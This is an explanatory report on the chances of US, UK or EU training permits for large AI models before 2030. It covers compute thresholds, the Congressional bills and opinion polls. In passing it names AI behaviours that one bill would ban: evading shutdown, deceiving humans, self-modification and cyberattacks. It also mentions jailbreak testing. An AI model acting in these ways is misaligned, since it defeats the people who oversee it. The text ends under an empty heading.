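# How likely training permits for large AI models are before 2030, and how AI timeline forecasts treat them

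## What counts as a training permit, and what "adopted before 2030" means

A training permit is a government approval that a developer must hold before it starts to train an AI model above a set size. Similarly, a utility needs a licence before it builds a nuclear reactor, and a drug company needs clearance before it tests a new medicine on people. As of early December 2026, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have no such rule for AI. A bill in the US Congress, written by the progressive wing of the Democratic Party, would halt the largest training runs and place them under a new federal department. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the bill as a permitting process in practice. Other accounts of the bill differ on this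 point, so the term needs a firm definition before anyone can estimate how likely permits are.

### Training runs, FLOP and compute thresholds

A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, the developer feeds the network text in small pieces called tokens, has it predict the next token, measures the error and nudges the parameters to reduce it. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months. This stage, pre-training, gives the model its basic abilities and usually takes most of the money and time. In post-training, the developer then refines the model's behaviour with further examples and rewards for good answers.

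The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Pre-training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so total FLOP is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By this estimate, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024), with 405 billion parameters and some 15.6 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10^25.

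A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP recur in laws and draft bills. 10^25 FLOP is about thirty times the computation used to train GPT-3 and roughly a quarter of that used in the Llama run, while 10^26 FLOP is about two and a half Llama runs. Running 10,000 chips at 400 trillion useful operations per second each, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month and 10^26 in about ten months.

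These figures are total operations over a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a speed. The two are easy to mix up. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe the 10^26 threshold in a 2024 California bill as operations "per second", although the bill counted the whole run. They also explain that supporters of the bill, which the governor vetoed, used 10^26 as a rough proxy for the models they wanted to cover, the generation after GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

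A fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of training compute for leading systems at about six months, or a tenfold rise about every twenty months. A rule that covers a handful of training runs in its first year may cover dozens by its fourth unless someone raises the threshold. A fixed threshold can also miss important models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that spends extra computation on reasoning before it answers, could outperform many leading models in coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below California's threshold.

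Counting computation is also harder than the approximation suggests. It is unclear whether repeated work counts twice when a run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, or whether the computation that produced synthetic training data counts at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that post-training, once about 1 per cent of the total, had grown to perhaps 10 to 20 per cent by 2025. Counting is harder for a permit than for a reporting duty, because the developer has to estimate the total in advance. The authorities would also have to take the estimate largely on trust because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the US, the UK and the EU have no independent technical means of checking reported figures.

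### A ladder of government powers

In public debate, people often use "licensing", "approval" and "oversight" to refer to quite different powers. The examples below all use the same invented developer, Larch, which plans to start a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 March and release the model in the autumn.

| Power | Invented example | When it can stop Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Notification duty | Larch tells a ministry about the run in February and starts on 1 March whatever the ministry thinks. | Never |
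| Published safety plan | Larch posts a plan for testing whether its model could help to make a bioweapon. It pays a fine if it ignores the plan. | Never directly; the fine comes afterwards |
| Outside audit | Independent auditors visit once a year, check whether staff follow the plan and report to a regulator. | Not by itself; a bad report may lead the regulator to use another power |
| Pre-deployment review | Larch finishes training and hands the model to a government laboratory, which finds a flaw and withholds consent to release. | After training, before release |
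| Emergency stop order | In May the half-trained model breaks into an outside network, and a minister orders Larch to halt the run. | Once somebody has found a danger |
| Training permit | Larch applies in December. The permit office finds its security too weak and refuses, so the run does not start. | Before the first step of training |
| Outright ban | The law forbids every run above 10^26 FLOP. Larch has nothing to apply for. | Before training, with no route to consent |

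If a training run needs a permit, it can't go ahead until the government approves it, so a slow review delays the developer even if officials have no objection. With a stop order, the run goes ahead until the government finds a danger and acts on it.

American law has so far imposed weaker requirements than a training permit. In *United States*, a survey from November 2026, the lawyer Tam lists a Californian act that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and an Illinois requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. Federal bills with stronger powers had not become law by then. The EU requires risk assessment, mitigation and incident reporting for models above 10^25 FLOP, but developers don't need its approval before training them. The UK tests models before release by agreement with their developers.

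Pre-deployment review is the measure people most often mistake for a training permit, and it comes in weak and strong forms. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* analyses a Senate bill, the Secure AI Act, that would require developers to give the government access to their most capable models for testing but would let them release the models without approval. The law firm calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". A stronger form appeared in 2026 without any statute. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says that OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that Axios then reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. This was in effect government approval, but it came after training had finished, so it could delay customers' access but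 not the training itself.

One law can include several levels of regulation. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, combines transparency reports and outside audits with an emergency authority. A single scheme can also set different thresholds for permits and bans. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which name thresholds. Two of the four would prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP and regulate it from 10^25. Another would prohibit training at 10^24 FLOP and regulate it from 10^22. However, the paper's "regulated" category covers both licensing and monitoring, and a developer who is only monitored can start training without a permit.

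### Four events that forecasts confuse

A headline that a country "moves to license AI training" may refer to any of four events, which can lie years apart.

The earliest step is the introduction of a bill, which takes only one willing sponsor and is little indication of how many legislators would vote for it. The current US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, reached the Senate on 23 September 2026 and the House a day later, and then went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the Act's Senate sponsor, Bernie Sanders, plans to revive the proposal when the new Congress meets in January, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports.

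A bill is enacted when it becomes law. In the United States, this normally requires both chambers of Congress to pass the same text and the president to sign it, so a vote in one chamber is not enough.

A law comes into force when its requirements become binding, and legislators often set that date well after enactment. Illinois, for example, had enacted its audit requirement by late 2026, but the first audits are due in 2028.

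Last, a permit office needs staff, forms, security clearances and written standards before it can decide applications. Legislators can set deadlines for this work. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists three sets of rules due within 180 days, including those for licensing outside auditors. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sketches a scheme in which the US government first asks companies to stop their largest runs, then sets up registration and licensing within about a year. Experience gives reason to doubt such schedules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on a proposed framework for testing models before release, points to a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

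The institute also notes that under the proposed framework a developer could release its model if the government's evaluators missed their deadline. An understaffed office would then let every model through. Under a true training permit, however, if the duty were in force and the office could not yet decide applications, no developer could lawfully start a run above the threshold. The law would then halt those runs even though legislators had not voted for a halt. Legislators can avoid this with a transition period, so the gap between the third event and the fourth may matter more for AI development than the date of the law.

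### The test for adoption

From here on, a jurisdiction has adopted a training permit if, by 31 December 2029, it has enacted a binding rule requiring government approval before a training run above a threshold can start. The jurisdictions are the United States at federal level, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Laws of individual US states or EU member states do not count.

A rule is "binding" if a developer who ignores it breaks the law. Regulations and executive orders with legal force count as well as statutes, and their adoption date is the day the government issues them in final form. Voluntary restraint does not count, even when it directly affects training. For example, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, but the company made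 that decision itself and can reverse it.

"Enacted" means that the test depends on the second of the four events. A law signed in October 2029 counts even if it takes effect in 2030 and the office opens in 2031. This makes the test easy to settle from public records, but adoption before 2030 does not imply that any government refuses or delays a run before 2030.

"May not start without approval" excludes rules that only require a developer to submit plans before a run. It also excludes rules that let a run start if the regulator doesn't respond within a waiting period, because nobody has approved the run. The approval must be for the run itself. Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a scheme in which AI companies would need a public charter to operate, renewable every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep.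 Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A chartered company could still start a run of any size without approval, so the scheme as outlined would not count. It would count if the charters required approval for each large run.

The threshold can be any level that covers the largest training runs at the time, and it can change. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, for example, starts at 10^25 operations and lets the head of the new department adjust the figure every year.

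According to The Standard's summary, the House version of that bill would also bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. This pause would be a temporary ban, because developers would have nothing to apply for while it lasted. It resembles an approval for the whole industry in that the government controls when training resumes, but it would end when the agency was ready, even if no official had reviewed any particular training run. Developers could then train unless another provision restricted them.

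A pause therefore counts as a training permit only if the law also requires approval for later training runs. Such a law counts from the day it is enacted, even if the agency does not exist yet. A pause without that requirement could still delay AI more than a permit would, so forecasters should count it as a separate kind of slowdown.

It is unclear whether the Sanders bill would require approval to develop the AI models it covers or only to deploy them, because news reports describe it differently. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would submit plans before development and need final approval before public deployment. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), mentions approval only for deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful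 AI in the US* reports that companies would need authorization to develop the models as well. Only the Tom's Guide description clearly meets the test for a training permit.

### Timeline forecasts, conditional forecasts and market prices

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated capability. For example, a forecast might give a 10 per cent chance by the end of 2027, 50 per cent by the end of 2031 and 80 per cent by the end of 2045, with the remaining 20 per cent for later dates or never. People usually quote only the median, which in this example is the end of 2031.

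A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption is true, as in "a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2031, if no government slows development". This forecast doesn't include the probability of a slowdown, so someone who thinks a serious one quite possible could give it and still expect the capability later than 2031 overall. A newspaper that repeats the date without the condition may attribute to the forecaster a view they don't hold.

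In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 7 cents implies a chance of about 7 per cent, but prices are a less reliable guide to the probability of unlikely events several years off. Suppose a contract on a permit law by the end of 2029 costs 5 cents, and a trader believes the true chance is 1 per cent. She can bet against the law at 95 cents and expect about 99 cents back, a gain of about 4 per cent over three years. A savings account may pay more, so she doesn't bet, and the price stays above her estimate.

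A contract's price also depends on the question's resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether it resolves yes or no. A contract that pays out when one chamber passes a bill should cost more than one that requires a signed law. A contract on "AI licensing" may pay out on a pre-deployment review requirement that doesn't regulate training runs.

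## What bills in the US Congress would require before training

No bill before Congress in early December 2026 clearly requires a training permit. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest, since it would immediately stop the largest training runs and later let companies resume them only with a federal charter. Most of the other proposals would apply when a developer releases a model, or after something has gone wrong.

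### Licensing proposals before 2025

The best-known early call for licensing came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create a new agency to license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities. The agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. He gave no compute threshold, and an "effort" could have meant a company, a model or a training run. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

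In September 2023, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, turned the idea into a short framework. Companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to register with an independent oversight body and get a licence from it. To keep the licence, they would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. The framework had no compute threshold and did not specify whether a developer needed the licence before training. It was an outline, with no legislative text for Congress to vote on.

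President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the Commerce Department of planned and ongoing training runs above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, but it did not require them to get permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later bills used the same threshold.

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* was one of the first bills to propose giving an agency oversight of individual models. It would have set up an office in the Commerce Department to review the most capable models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers before deployment. A group of senators led by Republican Mitt Romney introduced it on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed about two weeks later when that Congress ended.

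### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a full bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would put the Department of Energy, which oversees the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, in charge of testing AI systems that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would fall below that threshold.

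According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, the tests would include classified evaluations, third-party assessments and attacks at least as strong as real-world jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). The department would report its findings to the developer and work out ways to contain a dangerous system.

However, the bill restricts deployment and not the start of training. Nobody could deploy an advanced AI system without complying with the testing programme. To comply, a developer would have to take part and hand over the material the department requests, but its system would not have to pass the tests. Larch, the invented developer from the previous section, could therefore start its run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 March without asking for permission. Before the autumn release, it would have to let the department test the model. If it refused and released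 the model anyway, it would owe at least $1 million a day, or at least $365 million after a year. S. 2938 is thus the weak form of pre-deployment review, in which officials get access to a model but cannot veto its release.

The Act could still lead to a training permit later. The bill text on congress.wiki gives the energy secretary 360 days from enactment to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight of advanced AI. The testing programme would also have to develop options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, welcomes both provisions in its analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

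The recommendation under S. 2938 would not be binding, so Congress would have to pass a second law to act on it. If the president signed the bill in July 2027, the recommendation would be due in mid-2028, which would leave Congress about eighteen months to pass a permit law before 2030.

S. 2938 also supplied some of the language for the bill that followed. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" a list of characteristics, and the Energy Department would look for AI that fits this definition (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025, copy kept by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory). A year later, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* used almost the same words to describe systems that nobody would be allowed to build.

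### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill's lead sponsors are Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the training of other advanced systems, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to control that training after the pause.

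#### When the sponsors introduced it

News reports disagree on when the bill was introduced because its sponsors publicised it twice. A press release from Sen. Sanders's office on 3 September 2026, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the legislation as "forthcoming". The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) wrongly reported the same day that Sanders had introduced it. According to The Standard, he introduced S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 a day later. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Neither had become law by November.

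The definition of superintelligence narrowed between the two dates. The first summary included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. In the sponsors' second press release, which survives in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system has to exceed human performance across most domains. A model that was as good as people at many tasks but better at only a few would meet only the first definition. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, regardless of its performance on other tasks.

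Some early criticism concerns a draft that the sponsors later changed. A post on X with about 309,000 views claimed on 3 September that the Act would pause all AI development in the United States. The bill's pause applies only above the compute threshold, and according to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that it would not cover all AI systems.

#### The pause

The pause would apply at 10^25 operations and above, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938 and low enough to cover the Llama model. It would stop both pre-training and post-training, and companies could not deploy finished systems they had not yet released.

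The pause would begin at once, and the published summaries of the bill give no final date. Its end would depend partly on the new AI department being fully staffed, and new agencies can take years to fill their top posts. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. The president would appoint the head of the AI department, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report on the bill. A president can weaken an ordinary regulator by leaving its posts empty, but empty posts in this department would prolong the pause, so a president who wanted AI development to continue would have a reason to fill them quickly.

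#### What would need approval afterwards

Most of the apparent contradictions between the press accounts in the previous section disappear if approval of a company is separated from approval of a model. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, reports that any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. This charter is probably the authorization to develop or distribute models that Tom's Guide describes. Tom's Guide, Roll Call and the Los Angeles Times all report that approval would be required before deployment, but only Roll Call mentions plans before development.

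Under the scheme these accounts together describe, Larch would need a charter before it could build advanced AI. It would send the department a plan before its training run on 1 March, and it would need approval to release the model in the autumn.

This requirement is a training permit, and the Act meets the previous section's test for adoption, if the department has to approve the plan before Larch can start. If Larch only has to submit the plan, the requirement is a duty to notify, and a company with a charter could start a run of any size. Representative Jayapal's charter scheme fails the test for adoption for the same reason.

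The reporting slightly suggests that companies would only have to submit their plans before training, not get them approved. Roll Call says companies "submit" their plans and get "final approval" before public deployment. But "final" may imply an earlier approval, and Sanders and Casar's summary mentions review processes for safe development as well as deployment. The department would also write the detailed rules, and it might require approval of each plan even if Congress had not. That rule could come well after enactment.

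Read alongside the official summary that Stan reports, Tom's Guide's account more likely describes a licence for the company than a training permit, although on its own it looks like the latter. Enactment of the Sanders bill therefore wouldn't automatically mean a yes on the permit question, even though the bill would halt training more abruptly than a permit would. In any later version, the provision to check is the one on plans before development, particularly whether the department approves the plans or only receives them.

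#### The permanent ban and the penalties

No charter would allow a company to build superintelligence. HK01 reports that the bill forbids anyone to develop, deploy, own or fund it. The ban also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and improving or modifying themselves. In the second press release, Casar also lists the ability to develop new AI in place of humans.

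A developer often can't know before training whether a model will have one of these traits. This part of the bill would therefore mostly affect runs already under way and finished models. The department would monitor systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. It could also order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it, a power similar to an emergency stop order.

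The ban on these traits could matter more for timeline forecasts than the charter. Forecasters who expect very fast progress often do so because they think AI systems will take over AI research. A ban on self-improving systems would make automating AI research illegal, whereas a charter would slow the companies doing it.

The penalties are far heavier than those in S. 2938. Company decision-makers, and individuals acting outside any company, could face fines and up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its authorisation, assets and intellectual property, and the government could force it to dissolve. The sponsors call this a "corporate death penalty". By contrast, a developer with billions to spend could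 violate S. 2938 and pay its minimum fine of $1 million a day, unless a court set the fine much higher.

Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts parts of the bill but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. He argues that the United States needs an AI agency, as he told the Senate in 2023, and may need a temporary pause, perhaps lasting several years. Casar acknowledged that others in the technology industry object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the US pause would start whether or not they were reached.

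The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive asked for a more measured approach. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go either extremely right or extremely wrong.

### Weaker designs

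Several other proposals would regulate the same companies without making them wait for permission to train. One is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, it would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that tests models, a basis in law. It also defines terms such as "frontier AI framework", "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization". The first two also appear in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. These terms suggest a federal version of California's requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, with outside checks added.

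The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, goes further by allowing emergency orders, which might apply to a training run in progress but are not training permits. The licences in the bill are for outside auditors, not AI developers.

Anthropic has drafted a bill under which only a federal judge could order a suspension, so officials would have to persuade a court before they could stop anything. A training permit would instead require the developer to persuade officials before training. An agency with emergency powers falls between these two, since it can act without a court but must first find a reason to.

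The Senate's Secure AI Act, which the previous section described, is close to S. 2938, since neither bill gives officials a veto over release.

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat in the House, plans a bill called the Human Control Over AI Act. It has no provisions yet to place on the ladder, and its title could fit almost any of the powers there. In September 2026 Khanna called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Inspections could happen during a training run, but they would count as approval only if the run had to wait for them.

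The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would halt the construction of data centres. Over several years, this could limit the size of training runs by restricting the supply of computing power. A developer could still start a run of 10^26 FLOP in an existing data centre, so the moratorium is a different kind of slowdown from a permit requirement.

All of these bills were introduced in a Congress that ends on 3 January 2027, and their numbers will lapse then. A forecasting question about "S. 5493" could therefore resolve as no even if the next Congress passed the same text under a new number.

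### State law

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most capable AI models, and none of them requires prior approval. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to release a report with each new model, in addition to the safety frameworks and incident reports already mentioned. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's law also requires annual independent audits from 2028. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 came closer to regulating the start of training. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down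 completely, but not the state's consent.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Sponsors and status | Main terms | Approval before a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Blumenthal and Hawley; outline published September 2023 | Independent body licenses developers of sophisticated general-purpose models; no compute threshold | Unclear |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, S. 5616 | Romney and others; introduced December 2024, lapsed January 2025 | Commerce Department office reviews models before deployment | No |
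| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Hawley and Blumenthal; introduced September 2025 | Above 10^26 operations, Energy Department tests models before deployment; fine of at least $1 million a day | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 | Sanders and Casar; introduced 23 and 24 September 2026, then sent to committee | From 10^25 operations, training stops until a new department is ready; then company charters, plans before development and approval before deployment; up to 20 years in prison | Unclear; depends on whether the department must approve the plans |
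| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft; summary from Trahan's office | Legal basis for the Commerce Department's testing centre; safety frameworks and independent verification | No sign of it in the summary |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | House bill; summary from Trahan's office | Transparency reports, audits by licensed auditors, emergency orders | No |
| Secure AI Act | Senate bill | Government access to the most capable models for testing, with no veto over release | No |
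| Anthropic's draft bill | Company proposal | Only a federal judge can order a suspension | No |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna; planned | No bill text yet | Unknown |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214 | Senate bill; introduced March 2026 | Halt to data centre construction | No |

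## What polls show about support for prior approval

Large majorities of Americans say that AI is moving too fast and that someone should test powerful models before release. Pollsters have asked far less about training, and no major national poll in 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked directly whether a developer should need government approval before starting a large training run. Forecasters can only estimate support for training permits from questions about similar policies, and the answers can shift by 40 percentage points depending on which alternative the pollster offers.

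### The closest questions to a training permit

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the wording closest to prior approval. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes the institute as a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI. In June 2026, the institute asked likely voters about a policy under which "building AI systems more powerful than those currently in existence" would be illegal for the time being. Companies could build stronger systems only after more research had proved them safe.

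The institute calls this policy a ban, but it works much like a permit requirement, because nobody could build a stronger system until somebody had shown it would be safe. The question leaves out who would judge the research, so some respondents may have pictured a government office and others a panel of scientists.

Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent. They preferred mandatory safety and security measures, which the institute calls guardrails, to the same ban by 66 to 21 per cent. At least two thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation therefore did not choose it when the alternative was rules that let training continue. A permit is stricter than the guardrails and milder than the ban, and the institute did not offer voters an option in between.

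The AI Policy Institute had asked almost the same questions in January 2025 (*AIPI Toplines*, 2025). Respondents then preferred the ban to no regulation by 48 to 18 per cent, but preferred safety mandates to the ban by 58 to 20. Seventeen months later, the ban's lead over no regulation had grown from 30 points to 46, while its support against safety mandates had hardly changed. The comparison is rough, because the 2026 sample contained only likely voters and fewer of them were unsure. Still, it suggests that people became more opposed to leaving the industry unregulated but no more eager to stop it.

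The institute got a much higher figure in June 2026 by asking people whether they agreed with a statement. Eighty-two per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", and 8 per cent disagreed. This is weak evidence of support for a permit, because the statement doesn't mention a government and respondents tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, especially when they hear no argument against.

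### Testing and approval before release

Pollsters have asked more often about pre-deployment review. In January 2025, an AI Policy Institute poll commissioned by Transformer, a news site about AI, described mandates under which companies could release a model only "once a government oversight board certifies" that they had accounted for extreme risks. This is the strong form of review, in which officials can block a release. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported that respondents preferred it to no regulation by 73 to 7 per cent, with equal support from Democrats and Republicans.

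In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules, found that 71 per cent of Republican voters wanted mandatory independent tests of AI models and 17 per cent wanted voluntary ones, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). The other 12 per cent would let companies release models untested.

Urwin (2026), in *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, cites an Institute for Family Studies poll in which more than 80 per cent of Americans supported President Trump's plan to test models before release. But the order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 made the tests voluntary and expressly ruled out any licensing or permitting requirement, so a person could support "Trump's plan" and still oppose permits.

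The University of Maryland found that 84 per cent of Republicans and 81 per cent of Democrats would require companies to test AI programs that make decisions about people, such as on loans or jobs, before use. Overall support has barely changed since 2024, when it was 81 per cent. Most of these programs are far smaller than the models a compute threshold would cover, so the result shows that people accept the principle of testing before use, but not that they want it applied to training.

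Americans agree much less on who should do the checking. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 72 per cent of Americans want independent experts to test AI systems, but only 48 per cent want the government to do so. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of registered voters in which 28 per cent thought the technology industry should oversee AI, 26 per cent chose state governments and 24 per cent chose Congress. A federal permit office would need the public to accept a federal official making the decision.

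### Two polls on nearly the same policy

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89 per cent of adults support independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. A month earlier, an AI Policy Institute poll found 65 per cent support for a formal safety review of the most advanced models before release. The results differ by 24 points, although both policies put a check between training and release.

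Sponsorship is an unlikely explanation, since the lower figure comes from a group that wants stricter rules. Three differences in the questions could explain more:

- The institute told respondents that opponents feared red tape, slower innovation and too much official control. A question that omits such warnings usually gets more support.
- The institute let people answer "not sure", and 15 per cent did. Without them, support rises from 65 to about 77 per cent, which would close half the gap if Verasight's respondents had no such option.
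- Verasight asked about independent reviewers, while the institute mentioned government officials and their control over products. Vigers and Lall's figures show that Americans trust independent experts more with this task.

A permit campaign would involve organised opposition and a government reviewer, as the institute's question did. The institute's figure of 65 per cent is therefore the better guide to support in a real debate, although it concerns the release of models, not their training.

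Sponsors can also affect results by choosing what to ask about. FIRE, a free-speech group, reported in *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026) that 72 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI, and the same share were concerned about government regulation. Groups that favour AI rules rarely ask about the second concern in their polls.

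### Slower development and bans on superintelligence

After the November 2026 elections, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, said that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if development slows. He didn't name a poll, but the figure matches a survey that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technological competition. Vigers and Lall report that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep its safety and data-security rules for AI "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while 9 per cent preferred faster development.

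Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, lists the survey under September 2025, but Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* (2026) dates the interviews to between 25 April and 5 May 2025. Other pollsters have found similar majorities for caution. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 respondents favoured careful development, and The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77 per cent preferred getting AI right to moving fast.

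The 80 per cent figure is therefore probably sound, but it is weak evidence of support for permits. Gallup asked about maintaining rules, not adding new ones such as permits, and didn't ask about any particular rule. The 80 per cent would include someone who wants to keep only data-security standards.

Wiblin also said that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. None of the main 2026 polls has exactly these numbers. They most likely come from a series that YouGov runs for The Economist. In early May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent said too fast and 2 per cent too slow. Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) found 65 and 1 per cent, and in July it found 63 and 2. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) also gives 63 and 2, from a February survey.

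The apparent fall from 71 per cent in May to 63 per cent in July may come from how YouGov treated people without an opinion. The three May figures add up to 100, so YouGov either offered no "not sure" option or dropped the people who chose it. Without the unsure, the July figures become 71, 27 and 2 per cent, the same as in May.

*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. This is a different measure from the other 67 per cent figure. In the same poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly.

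Most people who want AI to slow down don't want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few Americans would stop AI completely, because most think the United States needs it to compete and must develop it faster than China. An older study by America's New Majority Project found that support for restrictions weakened when people considered the prospect of China leading in AI. A poll question about permits would probably get less support if it mentioned China.

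Superintelligence is an exception to this reluctance. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 63 per cent of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent it and 16 per cent disagreed. The Sanders–Casar bill combines a ban on superintelligence with a pause on other large training runs, so a poll that described the bill only by its title would overstate support for the pause.

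### Concern and regulation in general

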